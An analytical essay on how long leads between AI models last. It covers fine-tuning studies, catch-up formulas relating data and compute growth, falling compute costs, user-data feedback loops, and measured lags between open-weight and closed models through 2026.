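A base model whose score rises from 0.6 to 40.5 per cent when it is rewarded for giving its majority answer could clearly do much of the mathematics already, because this training can't supply a fact or method that the model never produces. The result is therefore better evidence about familiarity than ordinary fine-tuning on 600,000 solved problems, which might teach a model some mathematics. The published scores came from different test settings, though, which may explain why Oat-Zero appears to get worse. The drop in its score accounts for about 4 of the 44 points by which the MATH500 gap narrowed.

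DeepSeek-R1-Distill's lead did not disappear. Its developer trained it on the outputs of a much stronger reasoning model, a method called distillation. Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation can add reasoning ability beyond familiarity with a task. They also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length and so understated their lead.

Most of these comparisons are between a base model and its own descendants, which share the same pre-training, but Wang and Heckel's medical results include a lead between two different base models. On a test of diagnosing patients from their records, Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9 to 42.3 per cent after alignment, and MedGemma-3-4B, a larger model specialised in medicine, rose from 69.4 to 86 per cent. The gap between them fell only from 47.5 to 43.7 points.

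The method can also fail without a labelled example. When Wang and Heckel skipped that example, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its responses, because training rewarded only agreement among them. They also warn that majority voting doesn't suit code generation, where two correct programs may look quite different.

### A lead that returns on unseen experiments

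The evidence so far comes from tests closely related to the fine-tuning data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) also tests models on tasks outside that data. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 base models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, has 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They tested each model on new participants in those experiments, and then on 18 experiments that were not in the data.

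The table shows how much lower the loss was for a model ten times larger. The differences are in nats because the loss uses the natural logarithm.

| | Before fine-tuning | After | Share of the lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known experiments, Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 23% |
| Known experiments, Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 15% |
| Unseen experiments, Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.104 | 88% |
| Unseen experiments, Llama 3 | 0.204 | 0.172 | 84% |

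Fine-tuning on the same data nearly removed the larger models' lead on the known experiments, but most of it remained on the unseen ones. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one, Qwen3-14B, on the known experiments, but only three did so on the unseen ones. For the other eleven, training on millions of human choices helped less on unseen experiments than switching to a bigger untuned model would have.

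The lead seems to have shrunk so much on the known experiments because Oh and Gobet's models came close to a limit. People don't always choose the same way in the same situation, so no model can predict them perfectly. The models' scores fell within 0.028 nats of each other, and successive doublings of the data improved the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 by only 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. Oh and Gobet could not tell whether the limit comes from human behaviour or from what this kind of training can extract.

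After fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen3 was still 0.019 nats behind the largest. If each further doubling of the data helped it no more than the last doubling helped the largest model, it would need more than two doublings, or over five times the data, to catch up. This estimate is rough because it uses the largest model's learning curve in place of the smallest's.

The smallest model also closed most of the 0.019-nat gap without new data. When Oh and Gobet let LoRA fine-tuning adjust more weights, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 0.528 to 0.513. A data multiplier measured with small adapters may therefore partly reflect the experimenter's limit on how many weights could be adjusted.

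The Llama figures come from only three models, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, so "ten times larger" extrapolates slightly. The unseen tasks were all psychology experiments, so they test generality only narrowly. But the same models and the same fine-tuning produced both halves of the table, so weaker training can't explain why the lead remained in only one half.

*No Second Run* gives some further evidence that a lead can survive fine-tuning on a large amount of shared task data. Its developers compared their base model with three others before and after fine-tuning all four on the same data. Both times, their model was ahead of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and behind Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The light fine-tuning used about 6 billion tokens, some 30 times as many as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' mathematics set.

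This could be compatible with their reason for measuring learning aptitude, which is that base scores do not preserve rankings. Both would hold if the four models kept their overall order but changed order on particular tests, as they did on BFCL. Four models and one fine-tuning set, chosen by the developer of one of the models, can't show how often an order holds.

### Familiarity or a saturated test

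If a model's lead disappears once all the models are fine-tuned on the same data, the lead may have been familiarity with the task, which any model can acquire with enough examples. Or fine-tuning may have brought every model near the test's maximum score, hiding a difference that would still appear on other tests.

Familiarity better explains the newer models' lead on MMLU. A saturated test would also have obscured the differences due to compute, but those remained clear. Even before fine-tuning, the newer models had no significant lead when the answer options were hidden, so there was no sign of a broader advantage for the test to obscure. GSM8K has no comparison with hidden options, but the models with more compute stayed ahead there too.

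Saturation explains the psychology results better than familiarity with Psych-101, which can't account for the difference between known and unseen experiments. After the same training, the larger models' lead almost vanished on the known experiments, but most of it remained on the unseen ones.

These conclusions don't conflict, because the studies measured different leads. One compared older and newer models at equal compute, and the other compared smaller and larger models. Together, they suggest that fine-tuning on task data can remove the part of a lead that came from practice at the task. The part that came from a larger model or more pre-training can seem to disappear on a familiar test but reappear on a new task. For example, a rival model fine-tuned on a thousand labelled complaints might match the leader at sorting complaints but still be well behind when the company gives it a different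 task.

No study has yet compared a lead from task practice with a lead from extra pre-training compute in one design. An experimenter could do this by pre-training three models: a baseline, a second that differs only in having practice for the chosen task in its pre-training text, and a third with ten times the baseline's compute and no added practice. The experimenter would then fine-tune all three on the same examples, in nested sets from none to 100,000.

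The choice of tests matters most. Each model would take the original test, a harder version on which even the best model scored well below the maximum, and related tasks absent from the fine-tuning data. The practised model's lead should fade on the original and harder tests as the others catch up, which would confirm that the method removes a lead due to familiarity. If the high-compute model's lead also faded on all three, data could replace the extra compute. If it faded only on the original test, that test was saturated. The experimenter should report the data multiplier along with the gap.

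The experiment would also have to guard against fine-tuning that damages the stronger model. In the study by Kulkarni and colleagues, models fine-tuned on Python ended up with very similar losses on general text, largely regardless of how well they had done before. The stronger models lost their broad lead through forgetting, without the weaker ones learning anything to close it. Testing a copy of each model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the unseen tasks as well would reveal such forgetting.

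Such a study is feasible for models of moderate size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune all 56 models, and pre-training three small models from scratch would add to that. Access is a harder problem than compute because some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues note. Outsiders therefore can't always run even the simplest version of this test on the systems whose leads matter most.

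## How long a lead lasts in theory when later developers have similar data

Suppose model B can match model A at sorting complaints by training on M times as many examples, and M stays the same no matter how many examples A has used. A rival with model B then needs only the extra examples to catch up, so A's lead lasts until the rival has collected them.

### Catch-up time

Let both developers start with n examples, and let the leader stop there. The follower's collection grows by a factor of g every year, so after t years it holds n·g^t examples. The follower draws level when that equals M·n, which gives

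t = ln M / ln g

A lead with a multiplier M of 100 lasts two years against a rival whose data grows tenfold a year, and 6.6 years against one whose data doubles each year. The duration depends on the logarithm of M, so errors in measuring M matter less here than in a labelling budget. If an uncertain exponent puts M between 40 and 90, the lead still lasts between 1.6 and 2.0 years at tenfold growth.

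Leaders rarely stop, though. If the leader's data grows by a factor of h a year, the wait becomes

t = ln M / (ln g − ln h)

With M = 100 and g = 10, the follower takes 6.6 years to catch up instead of two if the leader's data grows fivefold a year. If both datasets grow at the same rate, the follower never catches up, and it reaches each level of performance a constant ln M / ln g years after the leader.

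The gap in loss still shrinks. When the models share a floor and an exponent β, the follower's reducible loss is always M^β times the leader's, or 26 per cent higher for M = 10 and β = 0.1. The table shows such a pair as both datasets grow tenfold a year.

| Year | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.629 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.315 | 0.065 |
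| 6 | 0.126 | 0.158 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.013 |

The follower stays a year behind and always needs ten times the data to match the leader, but the gap in loss falls by nine-tenths. A lead can therefore last when measured in examples or years while it shrinks in performance. This takes an enormous amount of data, since ten years of tenfold annual growth turns 1,000 examples into 10 trillion. If the data only doubled each year, the gap would take ten years to halve.

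If the advantage is a head start of a fixed number of examples, the delay shrinks too. Suppose A's lead is always worth 900 complaints, and the follower's data grows tenfold a year. When both have 100 complaints, the follower is a year behind. When both have 1,000, it is a little over three months behind, and at 10,000, about two weeks. The newer models' lead on MMLU behaved more like a head start than a multiplier, so it is the kind that disappears as data grows.

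### What "similar data" assumes

These calculations assume that the follower's examples are as good as the leader's. If each is worth half as much, the follower needs 2M times as many. That adds a year to the wait when the follower's data doubles annually, and just under four months when it grows tenfold.

To close a lead by collecting data, the follower must also be able to get more of it. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, give the example of ancient languages, where only a certain number of text fragments survive. The follower's dataset cannot grow for such a task, so collecting data cannot close the lead. More data can be collected for medical tests or robot trials, but how fast the follower's dataset grows depends on its budget.

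Both models must also have the same floor. If B's floor were 0.05 higher than A's, every gap in the table would be 0.05 larger, and the gap would never fall below 0.05.

The last assumption is that being ahead brings the leader no new data. More popular products collect more questions and corrections from users, so being ahead may make the leader's data grow faster.

### Improvements that everyone shares

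The analysis so far covers only changes in the amount of data. Methods also improve, and a new method that every developer adopts could help either the leader or the follower more.

Tucker and colleagues considered what would happen if all models began to learn from less data, and described two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it takes less data. The performance effect is that developers, including the leader, can achieve better performance with the same amount of data.

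They modelled the improvement in three ways. If f(d) is performance after d examples, a better method might act like extra data for everyone, f(d + c), or like a multiple of everyone's data, f(a·d). The third model is more general and covers any method that makes d examples worth more than d. The first two affect a lead differently. Suppose the leader has 10,000 examples, the follower has 1,000, and both use the same kind of model with β = 0.1. The follower's reducible loss is then 26 per cent higher than the leader's. If a new method makes each example count as ten for both developers, the gap stays at 26 per cent. If a new public base model is worth 9,000 extra examples to each of them, their totals become 19,000 and 10,000, and the gap falls to 7 per cent.

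Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply the two effects to the cost of training. Their longer version (2023) gives the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys an amount of computation f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware, and the algorithms f_a turn that computation into performance p. Both functions improve over time.

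Their illustration has three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the others catch up to that capability, the large investor has reached newer ones, so access spreads while the leader stays ahead.

The catch-up formula also applies to money. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, a developer with 1 per cent of the leader's budget matches the leader's present model after ln 100 / ln 4, or 3.3 years, though the leader will have a better model by then.

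Pilz and colleagues began by assuming, for simplicity, that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors share equally in efficiency gains, and that each can use only models it trained itself. The first two assumptions make the follower's delay look shorter than it is, because large investors have increased their spending faster than others and leading companies increasingly keep their algorithms secret. The third has the opposite effect, because companies also sell access to their models or publish the weights.

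The value of a leader's extra performance depends on the task. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model can add almost nothing, and followers catch up as they approach the same limit. In algorithmic trading, a trader with a tiny speed advantage can take all the profit. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such contests even when their lead is small. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into products that are inconvenient to switch away from.

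### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) quantifies this process by comparing a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 per model to a leader that starts with the same budget and increases it 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Each year, hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective.

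They converted computation C into loss with a version of the 2022 scaling law:

L(C) = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

At about 10^17 operations per dollar, $1,000 buys 10^20 operations, so both developers start with a reducible loss of about 0.85. The gap between them t years later is

gap = 0.85 · [ 3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.0^(−0.155t) ]

The 3.92 is the yearly growth factor in effective computation for both developers (1.4 × 2.8), and the 14.0 is the leader's growth factor including its rising budget. The next table is calculated from these values. Its last column shows how long the fixed-budget developer takes to reach the level the leader has in that year.

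| Year | Leader's spending advantage | Gap in loss | Follower's reducible loss, as a multiple of the leader's | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 1.9 | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 7.2 | 9.3 years |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 52 | 19 years |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then declines, because the leader gets less and less for its extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that, with current training methods, companies and countries may be unable to keep a large advantage through capital alone.

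In the other columns, however, the follower's delay grows every year. The follower has also fallen far behind in compute, and its reducible loss is a growing multiple of the leader's. Only the difference in loss converges, so the conclusion depends on whether that difference is the right measure.

The projection also assumes unrealistic spending. By year 20 the leader would be spending about 110 trillion dollars on one model, roughly a year of the world's economic output. But Gundlach and colleagues found that stopping the growth in investment after five years changes the gap very little, so the convergence doesn't depend on that spending. The timing is less certain because it varies with the scaling exponent. With the smaller exponent of 0.057 from the 2020 scaling law, they put the peak at about ten years.

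The growth rate of spending affects the size of the peak more than its date. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large investors doubled their training budgets every two years, or 1.4-fold a year, far below 3.57. With a rate of 1.4, the formula gives a peak gap of 0.07 after about four years.

### Whether a small gap in loss is a small lead

Gundlach and colleagues gave several reasons to think loss measures something important. Scores on MMLU follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against loss, so a gap in scores also opens and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer, but it still fades.

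They also asked how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts human writing better. With a 5 per cent chance of error, the expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. That gives 13 tokens when the gap peaks and about 220 in year 20. The number rises as the models become more alike, which supports their argument. But 220 tokens is less than a page, so an ideal judge could still tell the models apart quickly in year 20.

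They had doubts about their own argument, which treats learning as an approach to a fixed target, the distribution of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can change that target. A tiny difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in ability. For example, very little text involves elementary arithmetic, but a model has to know the rules of arithmetic to predict that text well. In a contest, an opponent can also seek out the situations where the weaker model fails.

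*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares all three authors, turned these doubts into a general result. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between a faster-growing and a slower-growing developer eventually vanishes, and "mighty" if it doesn't. It proves that any measure with an upper limit, such as accuracy, which can't exceed 100 per cent, is meek, provided that performance never falls as compute rises. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. That is extremely slow, so most unlimited measures are mighty.

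The same models can therefore converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a task needs many steps in a row, a model gets each step wrong with a small probability ε, and the errors are independent. The model then has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent and about 690 at 0.1 per cent, so a difference of 0.9 percentage points in error rate produces a tenfold difference in task length.

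Tucker and colleagues made a similar point in 2020. Improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the expected number of tasks a system completes before its first error from 99 to 999, even though the improvement looks minor.

This argument also implies that when two developers' data grows at the same rate, the gap in the length of tasks they can complete can widen while the gap in loss narrows. If the error on each step is proportional to reducible loss, the follower with M = 10 and β = 0.1 makes 26 per cent more errors than the leader, however much data they both have. When the leader can complete one-hour tasks, the follower can complete 48-minute tasks. After both have increased their data 1,024-fold, the leader can complete two-hour tasks and the follower 95-minute tasks. The gap in task length has doubled from about 12 minutes to 25, although the gap in loss has halved.

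The measure that matters depends on the customer. A company that checks every sorted complaint gains little from the better model once both are nearly always right, but a company that wants to leave the system unattended for a month cares about the time between errors. Similarly, chess engines can keep getting stronger against one another, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so the best engine's lead no longer matters for beating people.

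The distinction describes what happens as time goes to infinity, so it is a poor guide to any particular decade. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a gap on a meek measure first widens, and that convergence may take a long time. They also leave out prizes that go only to the best model, such as a government contract. The leader could win every such contract even as its margin shrank towards zero. If the leader keeps its efficiency gains to itself, the follower improves more slowly, but on a meek measure it still converges eventually as long as some progress is shared.

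### Compute as the unit

The calculations with budgets measure a lead in computation, for which the standard unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* defines this as the factor by which pre-training compute must grow to raise a test score as much as a given improvement does. It is like a data multiplier, but for compute instead of training examples.

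Epoch AI studied techniques that developers apply after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use tools or choosing the best of several answers. Most improved results on relevant tests by as much as using 5 to 30 times the pre-training compute would. The one-off cost was always under 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training and often under 0.1 per cent. A follower can afford these techniques, so a lead in pre-training compute is less secure than its cost suggests, unless the leader applies them to its own model too.

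Epoch AI later estimated the gain from OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute for earlier GPT models, used it to find the compute that would produce o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA, the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much compute. Across three tests and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. About a tenth of the wider set of tests they examined showed essentially no improvement.

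To convert a compute-equivalent gain into data, we have to specify how the model's size changes. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. A developer who follows the 2022 advice uses ten times the compute to train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text, so a gain of 10 is equivalent to 3.2 times the text only if the model grows by the same factor.

For a model of fixed size the answer is much larger, and it can fail to exist. Take the 2022 law with both exponents set to an illustrative 0.3, and start from the best split between size and text:

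| Compute-equivalent gain | Extra text needed if the model's size is fixed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19 times |
| 100 | over 500 million times |
| more than about 102 | no amount is enough |

Above a factor of about 102, the larger training run reaches a lower loss than the fixed-size model can reach. Epoch AI adds that for very large gains, there isn't enough text to carry out the equivalent training run.

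Converting a lead to labelled examples requires learning curves on the task itself. For example, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, for beating chance on MMLU, 64,000 task examples were equivalent to using about 23 times the pre-training compute.

### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

How long a lead in compute lasts depends on how quickly the cost of matching it falls. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware. Better algorithms alone halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.5 a year. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues used an estimate of a factor of 2.8 a year, based on pre-training.

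More recent figures are much higher. Among models released between 2023 and 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given score on a composite of ten tests fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score level, and by a factor of nearly 60 in a weighted average over the levels. These figures come from fitting a line, for each score, through the models that reached it with the least training compute.

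| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match a model with 1 per cent of its compute |
|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 4.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

The lowest estimate counts only improvements in pre-training. The higher ones also include fine-tuning, training to reason, and distillation from stronger models. They also rely on test scores, and developers increasingly prepare their models for well-known tests, so part of the apparent fall in cost may come from familiarity with the tests.

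Some of the compute has moved from training to answering. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times more tokens when it reasoned at length, and that roughly half of its compute-equivalent gain came from this extra reasoning. A calculation based only on training compute omits the compute used to achieve that half of the gain.

The difference between 16 and 60 comes entirely from the averaging method. At individual score levels, the compute required fell by a factor of between about 2 and about 30,000 per year, and a few steep lines raise the average a lot. Several lines also start from a model whose developer used an unusually large amount of compute, which makes the next efficient model look like rapid progress. The evidence supports a rate well above 3 for catching up on tests, but it isn't precise enough to choose between 16 and 60. These rates also describe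 how quickly the compute needed to repeat a leader's results falls, which may be faster than the leader's own progress.

Where the improvement comes from matters as much as its speed. A 2026 experiment trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the oldest text with the newest improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. On this evidence, better selection and filtering of text contributed about three times as much as better network designs and training methods.

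The models were tiny, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Small models probably benefit more from careful filtering than large ones, which have room for lower-quality text. Many design changes are also meant to make very large training runs possible, and small runs can't show that benefit. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that later developers have similar data. Followers can download public text collections as easily as the leader can, so progress that comes from public text spreads at once. But if the leader's progress comes from text it has selected or bought privately, followers don't share it, and the fast catch-up rates may not apply.

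### When a data lead feeds itself

A leader may also collect data that nobody else can, by observing how people use its product. Economists call this data-enabled learning. In the complaints example, the company gains a labelled example each time a customer corrects a wrongly sorted complaint. A better model attracts more customers, who supply more corrections, which improve the model further.

Let R be the ratio of the leader's data to the follower's, and U the ratio of their users. If every user supplies the same amount of data, this loop raises R when U is greater than R and lowers it when U is smaller. A leader with three times as many users therefore ends up with about three times as much data. With β = 0.1, the follower's reducible loss is then only 12 per cent higher than the leader's.

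The lead runs away only if users respond strongly to quality. Suppose a reducible loss 1 per cent lower gives the leader s per cent more users relative to its rival. The ratio of losses is R^β, so U = R^(βs), and this exceeds R only when

β·s > 1

For β = 0.1, the lead grows only if s is greater than 10. If s is 5 and the leader starts with four times the data, it attracts only twice as many users, so its data advantage shrinks. If s is 20, it attracts 16 times as many users, and its advantage grows. Flat learning curves therefore weaken the loop, because each extra example improves quality too little to attract many users.

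Leaders often have other advantages, however, such as an established customer base. If the leader would have k times the users even with an equally good model, then U = k·R^(βs), and for β·s below one the data ratio settles at k^(1/(1−βs)). With k = 3 and β·s = 0.5, the loop turns a threefold advantage in customers into a ninefold advantage in data, though the follower's reducible loss is only 25 per cent higher than the leader's.

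Tucker and colleagues describe situations where small differences in quality would matter more. A self-driving car has little commercial value until it is safe enough, so the first company to pass that threshold could take most of the customers, and s would be very large for a while. They also note that a firm with more customers gains more from the same improvement. A 5 per cent rise in user engagement is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand, so the larger firm can justify spending more on data.

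Better base models weaken the loop by making each new example from users less valuable. With a power-law loss, even an improvement that multiplies everyone's data makes an additional example less valuable, because diminishing returns outweigh the gain from each example counting for more. Tucker and colleagues suggest the opposite, on the grounds that each example counts for more. If β is 0.1 and a developer has 1,000 examples, a method that makes each count as ten reduces the benefit of the next example by 21 per cent. A base model worth 9,000 extra examples reduces it by 92 per cent.

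## What has happened to leads in practice

Published records give real leads in months, index points or amounts of computation. Nobody has measured these leads in training examples, so the records show how quickly rivals caught up but are only indirect evidence of whether extra data would have been enough.

Most of the records compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the companies behind the best open-weight models have roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power, so their results are a reasonable guide to how fast a follower with fewer resources can catch up.

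### How many months behind

Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines more than 50 tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

"Not clearly better" is a lenient test. The researchers recalculated the index many times from resampled results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

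At the end of the period, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was a little over six months behind by the stricter test. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so the two models would probably count as level by the generous test.

The gap in points provides a third estimate of the lag. It averaged 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same index therefore supports a lag of four, six or seven months, and the widely quoted figure of four is the most favourable to the followers.

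The real gap may be larger than any of these. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

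Tests of a single skill give similar lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates the lag for computer hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

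The narrowing may not have continued. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its index of hacking ability at 6 to 7 months, although its tests differ from AISI's. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

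Interested parties have published estimates too. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with a model Moonshot released ten weeks later, which rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't show how well the model can hack, so the release doesn't refute him. Epoch AI's later estimate of 6 to 7 months is at the low end of his range.

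Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, estimated the gap from the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a gap of 4.4 months for models running on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below.

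Sebastian Raschka, a language model engineer, dates each open-weight release and looks for the closed model that had already matched its score on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, reports that most open models were two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

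| What the test measures | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Length of task completed | to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
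| Hacking ability, Epoch AI's index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability, Raschka's index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that closed models' lead over open ones fell from 8.0 benchmark points in January 2024 to almost zero in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 as closed reasoning models improved.

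### How long a leading model stays unmatched

These lags measure how long ago a leader first reached the level that the follower has just matched. A developer who gets ahead would want to know how long its own model will go unmatched, which can be a very different number.

Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Raschka's data counts those 71 days as its lag. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post based on a test called WeirdML, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with this same Llama. The 71-day lag is the relevant one for a customer deciding whether to use Llama. If OpenAI wanted to know how long GPT-4's lead over open models had lasted, the relevant lag would be about 16 months.

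Both figures can be right because closed models improved slowly in between. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 129, so a single open release could overtake more than a year of closed-model progress. When the leader improves steadily and followers release models often, the two ways of timing a lead produce closer results. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later.

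Even then, a similar benchmark score didn't make the models equally useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think open models from mid-2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

GPT-4 also had an unusually long lead over closed rivals. It had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models had taken the top place, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Half of them held it for less than about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

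The seven-week figure understates how long developers lead, because the model that takes the top place often comes from the same company as the one it replaces. OpenAI's o1-mini held the top place for 96 days and o1 then held it for 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months straight. On the scores Epoch AI lists, OpenAI led again from April to November 2025 with four successive models. It lost the lead to Google for about three weeks, regained it on 11 December, and still held it when the data ended in June 2026.

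Those runs are less certain than they look, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with an uncertainty interval more than 10 points wide, so the data can't show which was better. Counting only clear differences would lengthen some models' leads but turn part of OpenAI's long run into a tie.

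Different models have continued to take the lead on other measures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

### A short lag without a change of leader

A follower can match each of the leader's models within months and still never lead. If the best score rises by 14 points a year and the follower is always four months behind, its score is always about 5 points lower, just as the smaller of two datasets never catches up if both grow at the same rate.

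Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model to reach the top of the index in that period was American.

In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). By then the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how old GLM-5.2's level was, but they don't show how long it would take to gain the other 9 points.

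AISI makes the same reservation about hacking. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but in April two newer closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Followers caught up with earlier progress in four to seven months, but they may not match those jumps as quickly.

Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about a year. But if the task length for closed models doubled every 4.5 months, catching up would take between two and three years. The estimated rates would therefore have to be very accurate to support a forecast. They also may not stay constant, since Mozilla found that the gap had narrowed and then widened again.

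A follower can also beat the leader on some tasks while still behind overall. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. A follower can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run of its simulated attack cost about 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, compared with 85 dollars for the older closed model that got equally far. Customers with routine work may switch to the follower long before it has the best model.

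### What later developers get from the same compute

Some of these followers caught up by using more compute than before. To see whether later developers also get more from a fixed amount, we need to compare models with equal pre-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this for models after post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a base model after pre-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (This is the third Zhang to come up here, after those who studied fine-tuning exponents and model rankings.)

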